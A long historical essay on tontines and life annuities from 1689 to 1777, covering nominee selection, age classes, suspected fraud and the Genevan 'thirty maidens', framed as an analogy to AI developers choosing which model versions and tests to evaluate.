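# Tontine nominees and cherry-picked AI evaluations: when the party that gains also chooses what is measured

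## How a tontine worked and who chose the life it depended on

A tontine was a loan that paid its lenders for as long as certain named people stayed alive. The borrower owed the same total every year. The lenders whose named person was still living shared that total, so each death raised the income of the remaining lenders. When the last named person died, the debt ended, and the borrower never repaid the original sum. Lorenzo Tonti, a Neapolitan at the French court, proposed the idea in the early 1650s. Louis XIV first put it into practice in 1689, and *Adverse Selection in the Irish Tontines of 1773, 1775, and 1777* (Li and Rothschild, 2016) counts fifteen issues by the French and British governments over the following century. Private borrowers copied them, and *Invested in identity* (Clements, 2018) lists more than thirty British buildings and bridges that tontines paid for between 1750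 and 1820.

The lender usually chose the person whose life the income depended on. A lender who named someone long-lived collected for more years and received a larger share in the later ones. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can be in a similar position, because they gain from good test results and often decide which version of a system to test and what questions to use.

### Four roles

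Clements separates four roles. The issuer borrowed the money, the subscriber paid for a share and named a life, the shareholder collected the yearly income, and the nominee was the person whose survival kept the income going. A subscriber who named himself and kept his share filled three of these roles, but different people could also fill them. In 1775 the Grand Lodge of English freemasons sold a hundred shares at £50 each to build its first hall in London. One buyer, the lawyer Henry Dagge, named his nephew, also called Henry Dagge, and sold the share for £52 in July 1798. The nephew died in September 1802, by which time the new shareholder had received about £13. Where no share changes hands, "subscriber" can mean both the person who pays and the person who receives the income.

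According to Li and Rothschild, most early European public debts that depended on somebody's survival did not require the subscriber to have an insurable interest in the nominee. In insurance law, a buyer has an insurable interest in a person if the buyer would lose something by that person's death. The English tontine of 1693 let a subscriber name anyone of any age. In 1774 Parliament prohibited life insurance on people in whose lives the buyer had no interest, but the Act did not cover tontines. Promoters seem to have noticed this exemption. The commissioners for a new bridge at Richmond, on the Thames, announced a £20,000 tontine that April, while the bill was in its final stages, and had sold all two hundred shares by the middle of May.

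Most people used this freedom modestly. In a tontine of the late 1780s for a Middlesex prison, Clements finds that subscribers placed 217 of the 300 shares on their own sons and daughters and 34 on themselves. Among the freemasons' hundred shares, 29 were on children, 18 on the subscribers themselves and seven on public figures, most often the young Prince of Wales, later George IV. Weir (1989), in *Tontines, Public Finance, and Revolution in France and England, 1688–1789*, judges that French subscribers also seldom named anyone outside the family. But children were also the most profitable nominees, because they had the most years left to live. Naming a daughter was both a way to provide for her and a good risk, so we cannot tell from a list of names which the father had in mind.

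### The same money in a tontine and in life annuities

Milevsky (2014), in *Portfolio Choice and Longevity Risk in the Late Seventeenth Century*, gives a simple example. A hundred subscribers pay £100 each into a tontine at 5 per cent. The issuer has £10,000 and owes £500 a year. While all hundred nominees are alive each share earns £5. When fifty are left it earns £10, when ten are left £50, and the last survivor's shareholder takes the whole £500. (Many real schemes froze the payments before that point. The 1693 tontine did so at seven survivors.)

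Suppose the same hundred people buy life annuities instead. A life annuity pays a fixed yearly sum for each nominee who is alive, whatever happens to the others. Its fair price depends on the death rate and the interest rate. Li and Rothschild use convenient figures, with every nominee having a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, at any age, and money earning 5 per cent. If *s* is the yearly chance of survival and *r* is the interest rate, the present value of £1 a year for life is *s*/(1 + *r*) plus its square, its cube and so on, which comes to *s*/(1 + *r* − *s*). With *s* at 0.975 and *r* at 0.05, this is exactly 13, so an annuity of £1 a year should cost £13, and £100 buys about £7.69 a year.

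So the annuity issuer pays £769 a year at first, compared with the tontine issuer's £500, but its payments fall with every death. It pays £385 when fifty people survive and £7.69 when one does. Adam Smith (1776), in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, saw this as the main difference for a treasury. Each death under separate annuities relieved the public revenue a little, while a tontine gave no relief until everyone in the group had died. He thought governments liked tontines anyway because they raised more money on the same revenue. Buyers, he argued, paid more for the right of survivorship than it was worth because of "the confidence which every man naturally has in his own good fortune".

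A subscriber gains from an annuity when the nominee lives a long time, and from a tontine when the nominee outlives the other nominees. Milevsky notes that someone certain of outliving the rest of the group should prefer a tontine.

### Who pays when nominees live longer than expected

The annuity issuer's liability is open because it promises a sum for each living nominee without knowing how many will be living. Suppose the true death rate is 20 per cent lower than the issuer thought, or 1 in 50 a year. In the formula, *s* becomes 0.98 and the value of £1 a year rises from £13 to £14. The issuer has sold for £13 something that costs £14 to provide, a loss of about 7 per cent of the true cost. On the £10,000 of annuities above, that leaves it about £769 short. Li and Rothschild write that the loss is approximately 15 per cent, but under their own formula a loss of that size requires a death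 rate about 40 per cent lower than the issuer thought.

The tontine issuer owes a fixed £500 a year until the last nominee dies, so longer lives only postpone the date when payments stop. In a pool of thirty nominees, on the same assumptions, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one will live another seventy years. At 5 per cent interest, payments due after year seventy make up less than 3.3 per cent of the value of a payment that lasts for ever. Li and Rothschild find that the issuer's losses on such a pool are very small, and by their formula the losses could not exceed about a quarter of one per cent even if none of the nominees ever died. With only five nominees, the loss is little more than 5 per cent when mortality falls by nine tenths.

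A death rate that never rises with age is unrealistic, and it makes the tontine look better because a few imaginary nominees live to 150. The freemasons' tontine, which ran from 1775 to 1862, provides a check against actual lifespans. At 5 per cent, payments after those 87 years would have made up about 1.4 per cent of a perpetual income's value in 1775, so immortal nominees would still have cost the Grand Lodge only about that much more.

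Subscribers whose nominees live longer gain at the expense of the other subscribers. In this version of the hundred-member example, half the nominees are ordinary lives, who die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. Subscribers chose the other half well enough that they die at 1 in 50. The table shows the payments after forty years, to the nearest pound.

| Year 40 | 100 ordinary lives | 50 ordinary, 50 picked |
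|---|---|---|
| Nominees still alive | 36 | 40 |
| Tontine: issuer pays | £500 | £500 |
| Tontine: the 50 ordinary shares receive | £250 | £225 |
| Tontine: the other 50 shares receive | £250 | £275 |
| Annuities: issuer pays | £279 | £311 |
| Annuities: the 50 ordinary contracts receive | £140 | £140 |
| Annuities: the other 50 contracts receive | £140 | £171 |

When some subscribers pick their nominees well, the ordinary subscribers lose nothing under the annuities, but under the tontine they lose £25 to the pickers that year and the issuer pays no more than before. If all hundred subscribers had picked equally well, the annuity issuer's bill would rise again, to £343, while in the tontine no one would gain an advantage, because more survivors would share the same £500. Li and Rothschild find that the transfer between subscribers is much larger than the cost to the issuer at every size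 of mortality gap they try, for pools of ten and of thirty. Their later article, *Selection and Redistribution in the Irish Tontines of 1773, 1775, and 1777* (2020), reports the same pattern in real records, where subscribers with Genevan nominees gained at the expense of the rest.

### Selection, care and fraud

That chosen nominees outlived other people does not prove that anyone chose well. There are at least three ways it can happen.

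The first is selection, in which the subscriber named someone with better prospects than the issuer assumed when setting the price. Economists call this adverse selection when the buyer knows, or can find out, more about the risk than the price reflects. It need not take much skill. Nobody names a child who is ill at the time, and that alone lowers deaths in the early years. Nominees may also come from a healthier town or class than the people on whom the issuer based its price, even if no subscriber considered this.

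Once the nominee has been chosen, a subscriber whose income depends on that person's survival has a reason to pay for a doctor. Tonti advertised this as a merit of his plan, which would lead husbands and wives to "take extremely good care of each other". Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that a contract changes how people behave once it is in force. With care, unlike selection, the tontine itself makes the nominee live longer.

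Fraud could make a nominee appear to live longer. Someone could go on collecting for a dead nominee, or pass off a living person under the dead one's name. Milevsky suspects that this happened in the 1693 tontine. Of its 1,013 nominees, mostly children, 27 died in the first two years, whereas the mortality table that the astronomer Edmond Halley published that year implied about 63. He proposes that some parents who lost a child gave the same name to a younger one and kept drawing the money, which the poor identity papers of the time would have allowed. Selection could explain the numbers about as well. Halley's table described a whole city, including the sick and poor, while each nominee was someone a subscriber had thought worth a £100 stake, at a time when a building labourer earned about £16 a year. If subscribers merely avoided sickly children, few nominees would be expected to die soon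 after nomination. Milevsky doubts that selection is the whole explanation and thinks fraud quite likely accounts for part of the high survival rate, though he grants that the evidence does not prove it.

Survival records alone rarely show whether nominees' apparent longevity came from selection, care or fraud. Li and Rothschild, who have far better data for a later period, say they cannot separate selection from the other two statistically, and they rely on outside facts, such as whether the nominees were too well known locally for anyone to impersonate.

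An annuity issuer had a reason to check whether nominees were still alive, since it paid every false claim out of its own funds. Weir points out that a tontine issuer had almost no reason to check until the very end, because it paid the same total however many nominees were alive, and the subscribers lost money to false claims. They had a stake in checking as a group, but a single subscriber had much less. With fifty claimants sharing £500, exposing one false claim raises everybody else's income from £10 to about £10.20. The freemasons printed the list of nominees, which let subscribers watch one another, and asked for certificates of life. In the early years they also accepted certificates from interested parties. One subscriber, William Atkinson, vouched for the daughter on whose life he was collecting.

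### The terms on the AI side

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Developers often have several versions of a model at once, called variants, which differ in training or settings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation is any organised test of a model, such as running a benchmark, asking people which of two answers they prefer, or trying to draw out harmful behaviour. That last use has become part of safety policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists capability evaluations as a risk management practice, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. An evaluation tests only one version of a model, with particular settings, on particular prompts (the questions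 or instructions it receives) and for particular users, and that combination is the evaluation subject.

A tontine and an AI evaluation can be compared by asking who gains from the result, who chooses the subject, what the test measures, and who bears the loss if the choice was a favourable one. In an evaluation, the developer plainly gains from a good score, but who loses depends on the kind of test. In a ranking, one model can rise only if another falls, so rival developers bear the loss, as the other subscribers did in a tontine. In a test against a fixed standard, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, rivals don't necessarily lose anything, and the loss from a flattering result falls on whoever relied on it, as it fell on the annuity issuer. A developer can often test several variants before deciding which result to publish, whereas a subscriber had to name a nominee before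 anybody could know how long that person would live.

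## The first state tontines: free choice of nominee and age classes, 1689 to the 1760s

France issued its first state tontine in 1689 and England followed in 1693, while the two countries were at war. The French divided their nominees into age classes and the English put all of theirs into one pool, so comparing the two loans shows how a simple grouping rule could deal with subscribers who named children.

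### How age classes limited the gain from naming a child

The French edict of 1689 set up 14 five-year age classes to group each nominee with people of about the same age. Rietsch, in *La sélection naturelle*, quotes the edict's stated reason for doing so, to establish "a more natural and more just order".

Suppose subscribers put £10,000 into a tontine paying 5 per cent a year, with one £100 share on each of fifty ten-year-olds and fifty forty-year-olds. At the death rates of French nominees of the time, 33 of the children and nine of the adults are alive forty years later. In a single pool, these 42 shares divide £500 and earn £11.90 each, so the children's shares together take £393. If the issuer separates the two ages, the shares in each class divide £250, so a share on a child earns £7.58 and a share on an adult £27.78. The death rates are the same, but the income freed when a forty-year-old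 dies now goes only to shares on the surviving forty-year-olds.

Children still have an advantage, because their class goes on drawing its £250 for about thirty years after the older class has died out. Tonti's original plan of 1653 paid the same 5 per cent to all ten of its classes, each of which covered seven years of age. According to Rietsch, people noticed the unfairness at once, and it contributed to the plan's failure. The 1689 edict paid children a lower rate than older nominees, though the rate changed only with every second class.

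Subscribers could still gain by choosing a nominee of the right age within a class. The mathematician Antoine Deparcieux complained in 1746 that it was unjust to give a nominee aged ten years and a day the same terms as one aged 17, 18 or 19. By his figures, a ten-year-old had a 35 per cent chance of living another sixty years, a fourteen-year-old 27 per cent and a nineteen-year-old 17 per cent. The possible gain was therefore modest in a five-year class and large in a ten-year class. Most French tontines used five-year classes, but those of 1733 and 1759 used ten-year classes. The Irish Parliament later used twenty-year classes with one rate for all, and Weir finds that subscribers favoured nominees in the youngest class, especially at its younger ages.

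Age classes also did not account for a nominee's health, sex or place of residence. They may have made these factors matter more, since a subscriber could no longer gain much just by naming somebody young.

From 1733 the French openly split each class into subdivisions, and the last survivor of each took its whole income. The edict presented this as a favour to subscribers, because it made more winners. Rietsch argues that the state gained more. Some subdivisions died out long before the whole class would have, and each extinction reduced the state's payments. But small groups also expose the issuer more to long-lived nominees, as the five-nominee pool in the previous section did. Subdivisions therefore brought the tontine a little closer to a life annuity.

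### England's single pool of 1693

The English tontine was part of the Million Act, with which Parliament hoped to raise £1 million for the war. A £100 share earned £10 a year until 1700 and £7 after that, plus whatever the deaths of other nominees added. All shares earned the same rate and belonged to one pool, whatever the nominee's age.

Milevsky estimates what a £100 share was worth by running 10,000 simulations with the nominees' actual ages, Halley's death rates and 6 per cent interest. A share was worth £142 with a ten-year-old nominee, the highest figure he reports for any age, £129 with a two-year-old, £126 with a 25-year-old and £94 with a 51-year-old. Most were a bargain because the tontine paid a generous rate, but the £48 difference between the ten-year-old and the 51-year-old came purely from the choice of nominee, and the other subscribers paid for it.

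The Act also promised that if the loan fell short by 1 May 1693, subscribers could exchange their shares for a life annuity of £14 a year on the same nominee. The loan raised only £377,600, and holders of £269,500 of that switched to the annuity. It too had one price for all ages. Milevsky values it at £188 on a ten-year-old and £127 on a person of 51, so the gain from naming a child was even larger, and this time the Treasury bore the cost. Halley remarked at the time that the government was selling the annuity for seven years' income when it was worth more than thirteen.

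Nearly all investors who held ten or more shares switched. Milevsky suggests that some of those who stayed may have liked the small chance of a very large income, or expected their nominees to live unusually long. If so, subscribers had in effect selected the remaining nominees twice, first by naming them and then by staying in the tontine. The luckiest of those who stayed had as nominee Elizabeth St John of Wimbledon, who was ten in 1693 and lived until 1783, when the share paid £1,081 for the year.

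### Whom the subscribers named

In an 1829 report, the government's actuary, John Finlaison, counted 1,002 nominees from 1693, 594 male and 408 female. Of these, 587 were under 11 and only 112 were over 21. Milevsky's figure of 1,013, with an average age of 11, comes from the list printed in 1694. Burton's *Nominees of the first British tontine of 1693* gives 1,012. The differences are too small to affect the argument.

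*Annuities*, an article in the 1842 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, uses Finlaison's figures to conclude that the subscribers "made a bad choice" of both age and sex. It explains that they had assumed younger nominees would live longer and boys were sturdier than girls, but small children died in large numbers and females outlived males. *Annuities* places little blame on the subscribers, since Parliament and Halley knew no better. It also guesses that subscribers picked pretty, healthy-looking children who were really prone to scrofula (a form of tuberculosis), and that most nominees lived in London or other crowded towns.

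The criticism of the nominees' ages is only partly fair. Babies were poor bets, but subscribers rarely named them. Only nine of the 519 nominees under ten were less than a year old. Because all ages shared a single pool, a child who had survived the first few years was a better nominee than any adult, as the £142 for a ten-year-old shows. The odd choices were the nominees in their thirties and forties, as Milevsky also remarks.

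The criticism of the sex ratio is better supported. In Milevsky's breakdown, about 30 per cent of the female nominees were alive in 1749, against 24 per cent of the males. The difference lies among those who were nine or older when named, since about a third of the younger boys and girls alike survived. Women made up a tenth of the investors, and 72 per cent of them named females. Milevsky thinks these women knew that girls lived longer, but they may instead have wanted to provide for daughters.

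### Did too few nominees die?

The subscribers complained that the nominees lived too long. The promoters had advertised the tontine with a forecast that 11 per cent of nominees would be alive in 1749, and when sales were slow they issued a second forecast of 4 per cent. With 4 per cent alive, a share would have paid £162 a year. In fact, 26 per cent were alive and a share paid £27.52.

*Don't Englishmen Die?* (Milevsky 2015), a book chapter, takes its title from a complaint in a pamphlet on the subject that a London lawyer named Woollaston published in 1718. Milevsky's earlier paper quotes an anonymous pamphlet from about the same time. Its writer compared the nominees' deaths with Halley's mortality table and found that the youngest children, who should have died fastest, hardly died at all. The writer called the disproportion "so vast that for that very reason it is incredible", accused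 particular ethnic groups of fraud, and invited subscribers to Tom's Coffee House in St Martin's Lane on 24 November 1718 to discuss how to stop it.

Milevsky takes the suspicion seriously. He points to the small number of deaths in the first two years and to a low death rate that lasted a decade. In 1703 the records listed 892 nominees as alive, when Halley's table implied 861, and only 0.2 per cent of his simulations produced more than 892 survivors. He adds that the Act for the 1789 tontine required elaborate proof that a nominee was alive and set the death penalty for impersonating one, so Parliament evidently thought the danger was real.

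The later figures support his case less strongly. The table shows the percentage of nominees alive. The Halley figures for 1695 and 1703 come from Milevsky's simulations, and the later ones come from applying Halley's table to the nominees' ages.

| Year | Promoters' second forecast | Halley's table | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1695 | – | 94 | 97 |
| 1703 | – | 85 | 88 |
| 1718 | 28 | 69 | 65 or 71 |
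| 1730 | 15 | 52 | 51 |
| 1749 | 4 | 24 | 26 |

(Two counts survive for 1718.) By the time of the pamphlets, the nominees overall were dying at about the rate Halley's table predicted. The subscribers had good reason to be angry, mainly with the promoters. Of the nominees under ten, 55 per cent were still alive 37 years later, and Halley's table gives about 56 per cent for children of their ages. Milevsky finds the 55 per cent remarkable, given that only 60 to 70 per cent of newborns reached ten, but nearly all these children were past their first year when subscribers named them.

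So the excess of survivors arose in the early years, mostly among the youngest children. By Milevsky's estimate, one-year-old nominees died at 4 per cent a year, against 14.5 per cent in Halley's table, while at eight and nine the nominees' death rate was slightly higher than Halley's. The estimate rests on a few dozen children at each age, and on the assumption that a list of dead nominees printed in 1730 is in order of death. Selection would produce this pattern. If many parents had substituted a younger child for a dead one, the excess should have grown with time. Some fraud may still have occurred, and subscribers may have had false names struck off after 1718, but fraud is not needed to explain the totals.

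### Why the two judgements can both be right

*Annuities* treats the 1693 nominees as short-lived, while Milevsky treats them as suspiciously long-lived, because they compare the nominees with different groups. Milevsky uses whole populations of the period, drawn from Halley's table for Breslau in Silesia and from English parish records. *Annuities* uses the nominees of the French tontines, the members of a London life insurance society, and other groups that were mostly better off or lived later.

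Of the nominees who were between three and five in 1693, 33 per cent were alive in 1749. They look ordinary compared with Halley's table, which predicts 32 per cent, but sickly compared with the French nominees, whose death rates predict 48 per cent.

Why the French nominees did so much better at the same ages is harder to explain. *Annuities* suggests that the English would have chosen "more judiciously" if their tontine had had age classes. This is plausible, because in a class of small children only a healthier child gives an advantage. Its remark about crowded towns explains less, since by its own account nearly all the French nominees came from Paris and its surroundings, and it considers the Parisians of the 1690s much shorter-lived than later Parisians. In England, moreover, Milevsky finds that 65 per cent of the investors from outside the London area stayed in the tontine, but only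 29 per cent of those from within it.

### Deparcieux's table of chosen lives

The French death rates come from Deparcieux's *Essai sur les probabilités de la durée de la vie humaine* of 1746, the first French mortality table. A mortality table starts with a round number of people at one age and shows how many are still alive at each later age. According to Ducel's *A. Deparcieux et l’Arithmétique Politique*, Deparcieux distrusted the burial registers of large towns. The tontines had better records, because their managers printed a list every year with the date of each nominee's death. Deparcieux used the tontines of 1689 and 1696, which together had more than 9,000 nominees.

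He first calculated the average death rate in the lists for each five-year age interval. He then applied these rates in turn to an imagined group of 1,000 people aged three, to find how many would still be alive at 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on. For example, the lists implied that about 5.4 per cent died between 7 and 12, so the 915 people alive at 7 fell to 866 at 12. Finally, he filled in the years between these ages and ended the table at 95, although a few nominees had lived to 97 or 98.

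Deparcieux's complete table is in IREM de Basse-Normandie's *Recueil des textes sur les statistiques* (2011), next to Halley's. Of 1,000 people alive at age three, Deparcieux has 581 alive at fifty and 310 at seventy. Halley's figures, rescaled to the same starting point, are 434 and 178. We can't attribute the difference to selection, because the two tables also describe different countries and social classes. For decades people assumed that careful choice explained the French nominees' long lives, but *Annuities* doubts this, arguing that subscribers in the 1690s knew too little to choose well.

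Deparcieux claimed only that his table held for people with life annuities. An insurer that uses it to price life insurance for the general public will expect too few deaths and charge too little. An annuity issuer that uses a table of the general public for buyers who are healthier than average will expect too many deaths and also charge too little. Britain did roughly this in 1808 with a table based on the town of Northampton, and Weir thinks Deparcieux's table would have been much more accurate.

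Even for an annuity issuer, though, a table of past nominees can underestimate how long the next ones will live, because it reflects how carefully people chose under the old terms. Most French subscribers named themselves or their relatives, in age classes that limited the reward for choosing well. If the issuer sells annuities at one price for all ages, buyers have a reason to choose nominees much more carefully, as Genevan bankers did in the 1770s. And if Milevsky is right about fraud, some of the long lives in tables drawn from tontine records are false.

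### Girls of about five

Popular histories often state that by the middle of the eighteenth century, investors had learned to buy tontine shares in the names of girls of about five, who had survived the dangerous years of early childhood and would outlive boys. The earliest traceable version is in a magazine-style article called "Death and the salesmen", which the blog Isegoria quotes at length. The article relies on old files at the Debt Management Office, the British government's bond-selling agency, and on an unnamed official there who had read them. It gives no numbers and does not say which tontines the files cover.

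The dates don't fit this account. According to Rietsch's list, Britain completed no state tontine between 1693 and 1765, so there were no new British nominees in the 1740s or 1750s for such files to record. The 1693 nominees don't fit it either. Among those aged three to five, 75 were girls and 108 were boys. France did issue tontines in these years, but Weir found that its subscribers mostly chose nominees from their own families.

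The story probably comes from French life annuities. It also circulates with a reference to an essay on them, about the "Thirty Maidens of Geneva", which STUMP's *Mortality with Meep* (2018) reproduces. Weir states that investors used pools of thirty girls mainly in annuities sold after 1770, and not in the earlier tontines. There is good evidence that tontine subscribers favoured children from 1693 onwards, but no published count shows that they preferred girls of five in the mid-century tontines.

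### France gives up the tontine

The same popular account holds that shrewd investors made tontines so expensive that governments abandoned them. The French government did abandon them because of the cost, but it gave other reasons. Its 1759 tontine was very popular and raised 49 million livres when the Crown had asked for 30 million. A royal declaration of 21 November 1763 ruled that the state would never open another tontine for any reason.

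Rietsch quotes the economist Forbonnais, who had called the tontine perhaps the most burdensome of all financial expedients, because it took almost a century to die out and usually carried a high rate of interest. An edict of 1770 likewise criticized tontines for paying the generous interest of a life annuity for nearly as long as a perpetual loan. Milevsky attributes the ban to the rates, not to the design of the tontine, but the edict objected to both. The combination was costly because the state paid a rate that made sense only if its debt shrank as people died, while the debt did not shrink until a whole class or subdivision was dead.

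Subscribers who named small children delayed that moment, but payments so far in the future added little to the cost of the loan. The passages Rietsch quotes from Forbonnais and the edict don't mention the choice of nominees.

In 1770 the finance minister, the abbé Terray, converted the existing tontines into life annuities. Weir calculates that the tontines would have cost the state another 297 million livres from then on, compared with 135 million for the annuities.

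## Genevan investors and their chosen girls, 1771 to 1789

After France gave up the tontine, it borrowed mainly through life annuities, and bankers in Geneva soon found a way to profit from them. Historians call their scheme the thirty maidens of Geneva, after the girls the bankers named on the contracts. Under a life annuity, the Treasury bore the cost when the bankers chose girls who lived long. In 1777 a Genevan syndicate used the same method in an Irish tontine, where the other subscribers bore the cost.

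### One price for every age

Between 1740 and 1754 the French Crown sold eight life annuity loans at rates that varied with the nominee's age. Velde and Weir (1992), in *The Financial Market and Government Debt Policy in France, 1746-1793*, judge that these rates were close to fair. In November 1757, during the Seven Years' War, the finance minister Jean de Boullongne went back to a single rate for all ages. Only three of the 14 large loans between then and 1787 varied the rate by age, and even those did not follow the mortality tables. By the late 1770s the usual rate was 10 per cent a year on one nominee, and lower on contracts that paid until the last of several nominees died.

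The yearly payment of 10 per cent overstated the buyer's return, because the buyer never got the capital back. The effective yield, which allows for this, is the interest rate at which the expected payments are worth what the buyer paid. Using Deparcieux's table, Velde and Weir calculate that an effective yield of 6 per cent required a yearly payment of about 7 per cent on a nominee aged seven, 8 per cent at forty, 9 per cent at fifty and 10 per cent at 55. A flat 10 per cent therefore yielded 6 per cent to a buyer who named someone of 55 and, on the same table, about 9 per cent to a buyer who named a child of seven.

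Deparcieux had dedicated his book to Boullongne eleven years earlier, in thanks for the minister's support, so ignorance does not explain the flat rate. Velde and Weir point to the pressure of war borrowing. *The "Thirty Maidens of Geneva"* (2017), a history blog post drawing on their article and on the historians Marc Cramer and James Macdonald, explains that too few people wanted a pension for their own old age to lend the Crown what it needed. The flat rate also attracted speculators, and the 1757 loan raised twice as much as any earlier one. According to Béguin and Pradier's *Emprunts souverains et vulnérabilité financière de la monarchie d'Ancien Régime* (2011), historians have also suggested that the Crown disliked promising more than 5 per cent on perpetual loans but struggled to sell them at that rate, and that a life annuity made the true cost of borrowing harder to see.

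Few buyers took full advantage at first. In the 1750s and 1760s most named themselves, their spouses or their adult servants. The law let them name anybody's child, but Velde and Weir identify two obstacles. If the child died early, the whole income would end. Someone also had to prove every year that she was still alive, which was troublesome when she was a stranger.

### Thirty girls at a time

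The Genevan banker Jacob Bouthillier Beaumont formed a syndicate to invest in the French loan of 1763 and refined his method in 1771. That June the abbé Terray, who had just wound up the tontines, offered a new annuity loan, and the bankers tried out their list of girls on it.

Joseph Cambon, who restructured the French debt during the Revolution, described the procedure in a 1794 report. Doctors helped draw up a list of girls who had survived the diseases of infancy and seemed to have the best constitutions. For each new loan, the bankers chose thirty names from the list, bought the same number of contracts on each, and divided the contracts equally among the participants. This limited the loss from any one girl's early death. If a girl died, an investor who had put 3,000 livres into a contract on her alone lost an income of 300 livres a year, while one who had spread the same sum over thirty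 girls lost only 10 livres a year.

The bankers also sold small shares in these pools. *The Case of the Undying Debt* (Velde, 2009) calls this an early example of securitization, the packaging of many separate claims into one saleable investment. The historian Herbert Lüthy, quoted in an Amis de Talleyrand study of Talleyrand's dealings with bankers, thought this changed the nature of the life annuity. It had been a personal or family arrangement that nobody else could easily value. Once a bank chose the nominees, followed their movements and collected the paperwork, the shares were interchangeable and investors could trade them like any other security.

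In the 1780s, Lüthy writes, girls came in groups of thirty, sixty or a hundred to prove to the French resident, France's diplomat in Geneva, that they were alive. On a printed form, he crossed out the names of any who had died and signed for the rest. The form stated that the girls had not signed because they had no interest in the annuities on their lives. *The "Thirty Maidens of Geneva"* says they reported to the resident every week, which seems unlikely because French annuitants normally gave proof of life twice a year.

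According to Velde and Weir, most of the girls were between five and ten and came from families with a record of good health and long life. The bankers named a girl only after she had survived smallpox or, later, been inoculated, which meant being given a mild case of the disease on purpose. Many were relatives of the investors. The nominees included two daughters and a son of Jean-Louis Pictet, one of the city's chief magistrates, so the "maidens" were not all girls. Investors paid for medical care, and Genevan newspapers reported on the children's health. Cambon added that some boys received a small pension for staying in the country and out of dangerous occupations. Because the bankers both selected the nominees and looked after them, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the results.

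### Did the girls live unusually long?

*The "Thirty Maidens of Geneva"* gives survival figures for three groups and attributes their survival to careful attention and Swiss air. The table compares these figures with the predictions of Deparcieux's life table for children aged seven.

| Group | Recorded | Deparcieux's table |
|---|---|---|
| First thirty nominees, after 20 years | 25 alive | 25 alive |
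| 22 nominees of 1778, in 1820 | 15 alive | 14 alive |
| Another early syndicate, average age at death | 63 | 55 |

Only the last group did clearly better than Deparcieux's table. The girls in the first two groups did not live much longer than the French nominees of the 1690s. Matching his figures was still impressive, because they described nominees who had also been chosen. Halley's table, which covered a whole city, would predict 24 and 11 survivors for those two groups.

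At a flat rate of 10 per cent, a nominee who never died would yield exactly 10 per cent, and an ordinary child from Deparcieux's table yielded about 9. An investor gained three percentage points by naming a child instead of a 55-year-old. Having Genevan doctors select the healthiest children could add no more than one. Most of the profit came from the nominee's age, which the Treasury could see on every contract and had decided not to charge for.

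Velde compared what the French state paid on its surviving life annuities during the nineteenth century with forecasts from two mortality tables. The forecast from Deparcieux's table was very close to the actual payments. A newer table by the mathematician Emmanuel-Étienne Duvillard, which the revolutionary government had used, predicted too many deaths. These annuities covered adults as well as children, so the comparison cannot isolate the Genevan nominees, but it gives no sign that the nominees as a whole lived longer than a careful reader of Deparcieux would have expected in the 1770s.

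Pooling reduced investors' losses from individual deaths but did not eliminate them. Jeanne Pictet died at four, when 164,469 livres depended on her life. When Pernette Elizabeth Martin died in July 1788, investors lost 212,197 livres of annuities, more than people believed depended on the life of Queen Marie Antoinette.

### How much French debt depended on them

According to Lapham's Quarterly, much of France's debt on the eve of the Revolution depended on only thirty girls. Life annuities were indeed a very large part of the debt. Béguin and Pradier give figures for May 1789 on the annuities that the Crown sold through the Paris city hall, its usual channel for long-term loans. Life annuities and perpetual annuities each represented more than 1.1 billion livres of capital, but life annuities accounted for 65 per cent of the total yearly interest of over 160 million livres.

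Many of these annuities were written on the lives of children. Velde and Weir think that purchases on the Genevan model probably made up a majority of flat-rate subscriptions in the 1780s. According to the essay that STUMP reproduces, three quarters of the annuities of 1782 were in the names of small children. *The "Thirty Maidens of Geneva"* reports that about three quarters of the money from flat-rate annuities between 1757 and 1787 came from buyers who named a third party. That figure is not limited to children, since the third party could also be the king. Geneva held roughly a third of such third-party contracts after 1775.

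None of this supports the claim about thirty girls. A large part of the debt rested on the lives of children, but there were far more than thirty of them. The bankers chose new names for each loan, some groups were two or three times as large, and investors elsewhere copied the method. If as much money had depended on each of thirty girls as on Pernette Martin, together they would have accounted for 6.4 million livres. If her figure was a yearly income, that is about 6 per cent of what the state paid on life annuities in 1789, and if it was capital, less than 1 per cent of the total.

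### Was it a bad bargain for France?

Cambon told the revolutionary assembly in 1794 that financiers had exploited the "imbecility" of the old government, and he blamed the annuities for part of the disorder in its finances. Jacques Necker, a Genevan banker, had sold many of these loans as finance minister. In his memoirs, Talleyrand accused him of borrowing on terms that enriched two banking houses through "thirty Genevan heads". One of the houses bore the name that Necker's brother used. Talleyrand is a poor witness here, since he admits in the same passage that he chose to oppose Necker to stand out from the crowd.

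Velde and Weir object that Cambon compared the annuities with the legal maximum interest rate of 5 per cent, at which the Crown could not have borrowed the money. To show that the annuities were a mistake, he needed to find a cheaper loan that investors would have made. Lenders feared default, and Velde and Weir find that every form of new borrowing had come to cost much more than the yields on old debt. *The "Thirty Maidens of Geneva"* reports Macdonald's evidence that the Genevan syndicates resold their shares at only a modest mark-up, which suggests that investors did not think them far better than other French loans. On this view, the high yield mostly compensated investors for lending to an unreliable borrower, and they obtained it by choosing young girls as nominees. Older people who bought annuities on their own lives got a much worse deal from the Crown.

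The lenders' fears were justified. The revolutionary government stopped selling life annuities and cut the payments on those with younger nominees to what it considered an actuarially fair rate. In 1797 the "Two-Thirds Bankruptcy" cut the national debt, including these annuities, by two thirds. The state resumed payment in coin only after Napoleon Bonaparte took power. By then an annuity on a Genevan nominee was worth much less than its investors had expected, even if she was still healthy.

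### The syndicate in the Irish tontine

Genevans also bought into the three tontines that the Irish Parliament issued in the 1770s. They held 42 of the 2,650 shares in 1773, 95 of 1,749 in 1775, and 985 of 2,988 in 1777. A share cost £100, and in 1777 it paid a basic rate of 7.5 per cent a year. The tontines divided nominees into those under 20, those aged 20 to 39, and those 40 or older.

Most of the Genevan money in 1777 came from one syndicate, which named 50 girls in the youngest class and held 710 of that class's 2,276 shares. The girls were 3.4 years old on average, and none was older than seven. Another 138 Genevan nominees in the class had 191 shares. The remaining 903 nominees, with 1,375 shares, averaged a little over eight years old, and 57 per cent were female. One of their subscribers was Nano Nagle, who founded an Irish order of nuns. She named a younger nun and later left her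 the share. The syndicate put about 14 shares on each girl, while other subscribers put an average of one or two on each nominee.

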